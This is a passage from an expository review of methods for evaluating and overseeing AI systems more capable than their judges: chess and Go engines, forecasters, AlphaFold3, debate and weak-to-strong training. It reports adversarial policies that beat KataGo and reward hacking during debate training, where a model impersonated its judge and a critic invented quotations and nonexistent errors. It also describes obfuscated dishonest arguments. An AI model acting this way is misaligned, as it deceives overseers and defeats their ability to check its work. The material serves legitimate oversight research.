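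Some of the failures would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found more failures by using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest gaps. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2 to 0.5%. Both figures depend on how the evaluators chose the positions, so neither is Leela's true failure rate.

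### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

We can check whether a system's forecasts for 2040 contradict each other without waiting to see which are right. Fluri and colleagues tried this in 2023 with two of OpenAI's language models. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of cases, and GPT-4's in 10.9%. Both models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current systems.

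Making a system pass one consistency check does not necessarily make it more consistent in general. In 2023, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its failures on paraphrases, where two wordings of a question should get the same answer, rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Contradictory probabilities are costly for anyone who bets on them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster two contracts, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader receives $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.10. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

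Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the trader's guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. Their imaginary market differs from the one above because each trade moves the price. If *p* is the forecaster's probability for the event and *q* the probability for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

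If the probabilities of an event and its negation are 0.6 and 0.5, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, and V is about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is almost 0.06. The larger value seems right, because 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while 0.89 for the event implies odds of only about 8 to 1.

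Guaranteed profit also gives different checks a common unit. Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. One, on conditional probabilities, requires that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equal the probability that both happen.

These checks still need someone to confirm that the questions are related as claimed. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, so two different answers could both be reasonable. Forecasts that influence events also pose a problem, since a public prediction that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle such cases.

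### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, leaving out forecasters that did worse than guessing.

The correlation between V and forecasting error varied widely between checks. For conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be *more* accurate.

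Over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of inconsistency, based on the variation expected from random sampling, had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this is because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, so consistency probably adds some information. With so few forecasters, it is hard to say how much.

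Paleka and colleagues found that making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Their program sent GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they no longer contradicted one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

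Consistency may help to compare forecasters that haven't been trained to be consistent, but if developers train a model on the checks, its results will be much less informative. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Evaluators can then see whether the correlations between consistency and accuracy hold over several years.

### What agreement among fallible people can establish

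Evaluators can also compare people's answers with one another. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how this can support a claim that a classifier categorises items more accurately than the average person who labelled them, even when nobody knows the true categories.

The argument starts with an upper limit on human accuracy. Two people who both label an item correctly must agree on it, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, the other is no less likely than usual to be right. Under that assumption, both are right at least *a* × *b* of the time, where *a* and *b* are their accuracies. If they are equally accurate and agree on 81% of items, *a*² is at most 0.81, so neither can be more than 90% accurate.

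Xu and colleagues use the classifier's rate of agreement with pooled human labels, such as those chosen by majority vote, as a lower bound on its accuracy. They assume that where the majority is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. Suppose the majority is right on 900 of 1,000 items and wrong on 100, and the classifier agrees with it on 880 of the 900 and 40 of the 100, for an agreement rate of 92%. Under the assumption, the classifier should also give the true label on at least 40 of the 100 items the majority got wrong, so its accuracy is at least (880 + 40) / 1,000, or 92%.

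If the floor on the classifier's accuracy is above the ceiling on the labellers' average accuracy, the classifier beats the average labeller. Xu and colleagues applied this test to 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ceiling for the people was 90.4%, and the floor for a program called SemBERT was 91.9%.

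They put their confidence in this result at 99.99%, after allowing for the limited number of items. However, they calculated that figure from an approximate ceiling of 87.9%, which is not a guaranteed limit for small groups of labellers. For example, if one of two people is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree half the time. Their average accuracy is 75%, which exceeds the approximate ceiling of √0.5, or 71%. Putting the strict ceiling of 90.4% into the same formula gives a confidence of about 70%.

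The assumption behind the floor is also doubtful for a classifier that learned from human labels. A program that copied every majority label would agree with the majority 100% of the time, including on the 100 items where the majority was wrong, so its true accuracy would be 90%. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held for counting coloured shapes in pictures, where the true answers were known. The assumptions may not hold for judging sentences, where people and a program trained on their labels could easily share misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers wherever possible to test the assumptions.

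The method also needs people who can do the task fairly well. It could not certify AlphaFold, because people's guesses at protein structures would be almost useless for measuring its accuracy.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo that ordinary games had not revealed. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

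The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

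This adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. Searching more positions helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

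The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo rating can't represent such a cycle. The attack also works without a computer's precision. An expert Go player on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against an updated KataGo, it won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences.

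- They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for longer. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a different trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. The resulting KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already met, but the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.
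- They trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences that people would find minor. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against a fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. Their defences also increased the compute needed to find new attacks. In 2024, however, a defended program's success against an old adversary was still poor evidence that it could resist a new one.

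KataGo's average strength and its worst-case strength are therefore very different. A program could misjudge one kind of position in a billion and hardly ever lose an ordinary game, yet lose every time to an opponent who knows how to create that position. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without finding this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Average performance is still the right measure in some applications, such as weather forecasting, where no opponent is trying to exploit the model's mistakes. It is a poor guide where someone stands to gain from a system's failures and can practise on a copy.

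### Ligands that should no longer fit

Some evaluators change a question so that the correct answer should change, then check whether the program's answer changes too. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, testing AlphaFold3 and three other programs that predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand. Although AlphaFold3 is very accurate on a common test of such predictions, they asked whether it and the others had learned why a ligand attaches or only where ligands usually go.

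Masters and colleagues' main example was the protein CDK2 with ATP, a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy. Eleven of the protein's amino acids touch the ATP. In one version, the researchers replaced all eleven with glycine, which is very small, to remove the parts that hold the ATP in place. In another, they replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky, to fill the space. In a third, they used amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

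All four programs placed the ATP roughly correctly in the original protein and left it in much the same place after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, two still put it entirely inside the pocket, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The programs' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with a protein that was not in the data. Three programs again kept the ligand close to its original position after every change. The fourth had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

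They then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. After each type of change, it left the ligand in its original position in more than half of the cases it had previously predicted correctly. Its confidence scores were little help. Among predictions scoring above 80, 42% to 52% still matched the original position, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

A likely cause is that most of these programs look up proteins with related sequences and known structures. Changing eleven amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which relatives they find, so much of their input stays the same. This matters because a mutation in the binding site can make a tumour or a bacterium resistant to a drug, and a chemist would want the program's prediction to reflect that mutation.

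The strength of this evidence depends on whether the ligand really would have come loose. Masters and colleagues tested this with physics simulations instead of laboratory experiments. In the simulations, ATP stayed attached to the original CDK2 61% of the time. It never stayed attached after the changes to phenylalanine or to dissimilar amino acids, so the programs do seem to have been wrong there. But after the change to glycine it stayed attached 42% of the time, so leaving it in place may have been a reasonable prediction. The reported simulations did not cover the 285 complexes.

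Expert expectations can also mislead in the other direction. In another test, Masters and colleagues added small chemical groups to a sugar, one at a time, to stop it from binding to an enzyme. The program Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the enzyme's pocket after the first addition, which they credited as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar was still attached 81% of the time after that addition, compared with 91% before it, so the three programs that left it in place may have been right.

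### Consistent mistakes

A system can give consistent answers and still be wrong. A chess engine that rated every position as exactly even would be useless, but it would pass all four of the tests that Leela sometimes failed. A weather model that was always two degrees too warm could also be perfectly consistent. If 1% of separate pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 0.5% of the answers must be wrong, but all of them could be.

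Consistency checks can therefore refute a claim of competence but never establish one. They also refute less than they may seem to. Leela's contradictions prove that some of its ratings are badly wrong, but it can still beat any human player. Similarly, a failed search for adversaries shows only that nobody has yet found a way to win, which was true of KataGo for years before someone found one.

Among these methods, only the bound from labellers' agreement gives a positive result, and it depends on assumptions about how people and programs make mistakes. The agreement figures can't confirm those assumptions, since a classifier that shares people's errors and one that makes none of them can agree with people equally often. Telling the two apart requires the true answers to at least a few of the questions.

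## Judges weaker than the system they judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker models supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't measure how well such a method works on questions that nobody can answer, because they can't tell how often the judge is right. So they choose questions whose answers they know, keep the answers for scoring, and handicap the judge, for example by recruiting people who know little about the subject, using a smaller model, or hiding from the judge a text that the question is about.

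*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did much better than the chatbot did alone or than they did without it. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who supply the correct answers.

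### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

A small model can also supervise the training of a larger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using language models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to about ten million.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled new questions, and they trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
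3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If a small model scores 60%, and a large model scores 78% after learning from the small one and 90% after learning from correct answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

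A large model can outperform its supervisor because it already knows much from earlier training on text, and the supervisor's labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets a fifth of them wrong, with no clear pattern. A large model trained on these labels, if it can already understand the reviews, will more easily learn to tell praise from complaint than memorize the mistakes. But if the small model always takes sarcasm literally, the large one may learn to do so too.

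Large models nearly always beat their supervisors, but how much of the gap they recovered depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size |
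| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

Burns and colleagues improved on this by changing the training so that it also strengthened the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where those contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they improved results by training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last and each supervising the next. Neither method worked on every task.

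Where the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language questions, but the researchers could find the peak only by checking against the correct answers. They also needed those answers to measure the ceiling, so nobody can calculate a PGR for a task where people don't have the correct answers.

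Later work has mostly made the limits clearer. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition the PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that the main limits come from the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and from training that fits its labels too closely. For tasks with numerical answers, it also proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Measuring that disagreement doesn't require an answer key, but checking the assumptions is harder, because a student that had learned nothing useful would also disagree with its supervisor.

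### The theory of debate

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor gets no help. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping a weaker judge by having two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers to a question. The judge then decides which system is right. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so that a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. The paper's only experiment was a simple one with images of handwritten digits.

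"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge. It supports the idea with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with little time who reads a single argument can confirm only answers that have a short proof. A judge who hears two perfect debaters can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. For example, to test the claim that White can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves, one debater plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

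Perfect play in a debate may require an astronomical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. For a problem of size *n* = 100, *n*² steps would be 10,000, while 2ⁿ would be about 10³⁰.

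In the simplest case, a procedure reaches the answer through a long series of steps, each of which a person could judge. One debater writes out all the steps, the other names one it disputes, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater only has to run the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to systems that act partly at random.

The theorem covers only questions for which such a procedure exists, and it assumes that people judge individual steps correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the second assumption. Its guarantees depend instead on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Users of the method must estimate both rates.

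Another problem is what Beth Barnes called obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into a thousand smaller ones. At least one of them must be false, but the argument is built so that neither side can find it. The honest debater may be sure the argument is wrong and still be unable to name a faulty step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle arguments whose mistakes are hard to locate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of picking out the false one. If the estimator gives each of a thousand independent claims a probability of 99.9%, the probability that all are true is only about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. The prover can then challenge the estimates, and the debate continues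 on a smaller claim.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win such a debate with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. An argument with a thousand independent steps that must all hold fails this condition, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. Long arguments of this kind may therefore still defeat the judge.

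### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges, who were either people or language models, could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story. A program marked the quotations that appeared in it.

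The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also had judges answer without help.

| Method | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For comparison, a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When judging debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

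Khan and colleagues then made the systems more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one that a separate model rated highest. This made judges more accurate in debate, because debaters arguing for the correct answer gained more than those arguing for the wrong one. It made judges less accurate in consultancy. Training a model to win a judge's approval is roughly like consultancy, so the consultancy result matters at least as much as the debate result.

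The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not have known. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

### Debates without a hidden text

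*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and the interpretation of images. In most of these, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped reliably only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore seems to have come from passing information to the judge, and less from exposing bad reasoning.

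Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few outsiders know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Roughly half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Every participant chose between two specific statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

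Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy than it seems, because the debate group began ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The final scores differ by nine points, but with about a hundred people in each of the trial's five conditions, the standard error of that difference is about seven points.

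Guessing would have produced 50%, so even after a debate the participants were not much better than chance. In the story experiment people reached 88%. The tasks and participants differed in many ways, but one obvious difference is that Carro and colleagues' debaters could not prove that a quotation was genuine. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

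The effect of debate on model judges' accuracy varied by model. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no artificial beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, though they did not vary the gap directly, and the success with human judges doesn't fully fit this pattern. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

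### Training with a debate

The debaters in these experiments had already finished their training. But debate was originally a proposal for training models, and developers who train a model against a weak judge also face reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash series to solve mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. In one version, the judge read only each solution. In the other, it also read a critique by a second copy of the model in training, whose reward rose as the solution's reward fell.

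Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate while the reward went up. The model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and well before the end of training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed at about its initial accuracy for much longer, and the model kept its peak accuracy instead of declining. This is valuable because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when the peak has passed.

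The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

of the difference. This is not comparable with Burns and colleagues' figures, because it measures from the model trained without a critic and they measured from the supervisor. The judge's own accuracy on the problems was 66.7%. Measured from there, training with a critic recovered about three quarters of the gap, and training without one recovered just over half.

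The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which convinced the judge whether or not they were right, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and reported nonexistent errors in correct solutions. Letting the other side reply made up for some of the judge's weakness. The researchers think that training with debate will lead to hacking unless developers restrict the players.

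### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Most of these studies test one or a few gaps in capability between judge and system. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to find a general relationship between the size of that gap and the success of oversight. They treat oversight as a game that the overseer wins by detecting the other system's deception, and they give each side an Elo rating that depends on its general capability. If neither role had an advantage, an overseer rated 200 points lower would win about 24% of the time. In practice, one role may have an advantage, since catching a lie may be easier or harder than telling one.

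Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding a deliberately hidden flaw in a program, and a war game. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger, and debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between overseer and system.

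They also studied nested oversight, in which people check a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on, much as Burns and colleagues did with chess puzzles. Smaller steps make each check more likely to succeed but require more checks. If each check succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The players in these games were existing language models, so any estimate for a gap larger than the gaps between them is an extrapolation.

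### Judges that make the same mistakes

When a task is too hard for one judge, using several can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With seven judges, it is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no matter how many judges are used.

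Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. They compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from their accuracies. They also found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that weak-to-strong training works better when supervisor and student differ. A judge can correct a system only where it has information the system lacks, and it has less such information when both were trained on much the same text.

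An experiment by Carro and colleagues illustrates how panels of model judges handle shared mistakes. The researchers instructed the judges to start with a correct or mistaken belief about a topic, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models. Because the researchers planted the mistaken beliefs, the experiment does not measure how often models share a mistake.

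Debate between similar models, like Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, can miss mistakes that both models make. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a test in which two expert models work together to find the truth instead of defending fixed sides. The test uses only questions on which the experts disagree at the start. This ensures that the disputes are real, but it also means the judge never sees a mistake that both experts share.

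### What carries over to questions nobody can answer

In all of these experiments, somebody had the facts that the judge lacked. The story existed, so a program could check quotations against it, and the mathematics problems had reference answers. In a domain beyond direct human access, nobody has the missing facts, which affects some of the findings more than others.

These failures probably also occur when no human knows the answer. If a persuasive consultant can mislead a judge about a story that other people have read, there is no reason to expect judges to do better when nobody has read it. The same is true of critics that bluff and of judges that share a system's mistakes. The details may change with human judges, because Kenton and colleagues used a judge and a model from the same family, and people have different weaknesses.

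The successes with hidden texts carry over only where the judge has some equivalent of the verified quotation. In a debate about a protein, one side might cite a laboratory measurement that places two amino acids close together, and the judge could trust that measurement without being able to predict the protein's structure. If no laboratory has measured anything about the protein, the debaters can make up claims and the judge has no measurement to check them against.

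Weak-to-strong training needs a supervisor whose labels are better than chance. People's guesses at protein structures would be no better than chance, so a model trained on them would probably learn little, just as models learned almost nothing from the weakest supervisors in the chess experiments. Burns and colleagues also warn that their large models had seen human-level work on many of the tasks during training. Skills that no person has displayed may be harder to draw out. However, the researchers found that a model trained on unlabelled images could learn to classify them better than its weak supervisor, so a model does not always need to have seen examples of the task.

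The theorems about debate depend on what the debaters can compute, not on what people know. For example, the amplitude of a string in a quantum circuit is a sum over an enormous number of paths through the circuit. One debater could state the total and the value of each half of the sum, and the other could pick the half it believes is wrong. They would keep halving the sum until one path was left, whose value the judge could calculate. For a circuit with 100 qubits and 40 layers of operations, that would take about 4,000 rounds. But to identify the wrong half each time, the honest debater has to know the values of sums that nobody can calculate for a large enough circuit.

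Experimenters could make the judge's handicap more realistic by borrowing targets from CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction. Two systems would argue over which of two predicted structures was closer to the real one, and the judge would choose before any laboratory published the answer. If the arguments improved the judge's choices, that would be evidence that they help with questions people could not have answered themselves, at least for proteins that laboratories can measure.

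## Examining the system's internals

Evaluators use debates, contests and consistency checks to judge a system by its outputs. With a neural network, they can also examine how it produces those outputs, because anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in the calculation. The network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. One of AlphaZero's layers produces 16,384 activations for a single chess position. None of them is labelled, so reading them all would not reduce what Humphreys calls epistemic opacity.

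### Reading a known concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a known concept in a network's activations. One such concept in chess is the bishop pair. Each player starts with one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and keeping both is usually a small advantage. Researchers can use a probe to test whether a layer of the network registers that a player still has both bishops.

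1. They collect many positions, half of them with a bishop pair for the player to move, and label each one "yes" or "no".
2. They run the network on every position and record the layer's activations.
3. They fit the probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. Only the probe's weights change during fitting. The network stays as it was.
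4. They test the probe on new positions, where guessing would be right half the time.

A probe's high score may still be weak evidence of what the network has learned, because the board itself shows whether a player has both bishops. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw board position and to the activations of an untrained network. If those probes do just as well, training has not made the concept easier for a probe to detect.

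*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) fitted probes for more than a hundred human chess concepts, at every layer and at many points in training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet many of the concepts became readable, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The probes' accuracy usually rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. The researchers also predicted the network's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side, and the values this implied for a knight or a rook ended up close to those beginners learn.

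One probe was trained to reproduce the overall score that Stockfish's formula gives a position. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the network had already allowed for the capture, which Stockfish handles in its search rather than in the formula.

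A successful probe proves that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared one, and the measure hardly helped to predict the network's evaluations. To establish that a network uses a concept, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. The same caution applies to models of proteins. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, describes a model in which up to 63% of the strongest links were between amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% expected by chance. The review notes that this does not prove the model relies on structure to make its predictions.

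Probing also requires someone to name the concept beforehand. When McGrath and colleagues used an algorithm to find patterns in AlphaZero's later layers without specifying concepts first, most of the patterns remained unexplained.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

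They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares possible continuations of a game. For each position they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, like a probe's, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a total at each step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and the worse continuation. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.) Among the lists that satisfied all the inequalities, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero. The calculation uses no human labels. To find things the program had learned late, they drew the positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

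Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fitted the same weights. As a student they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
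- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce, and again from the same number of patterns from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better, which removed 27.1% of what was left.

At those rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would remain. "Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since any description in words will resemble ideas that already have names.

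In one example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces, a sacrifice that works only because of this seemingly wasteful detour.

### What the grandmasters learned

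The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
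|---|---|---|
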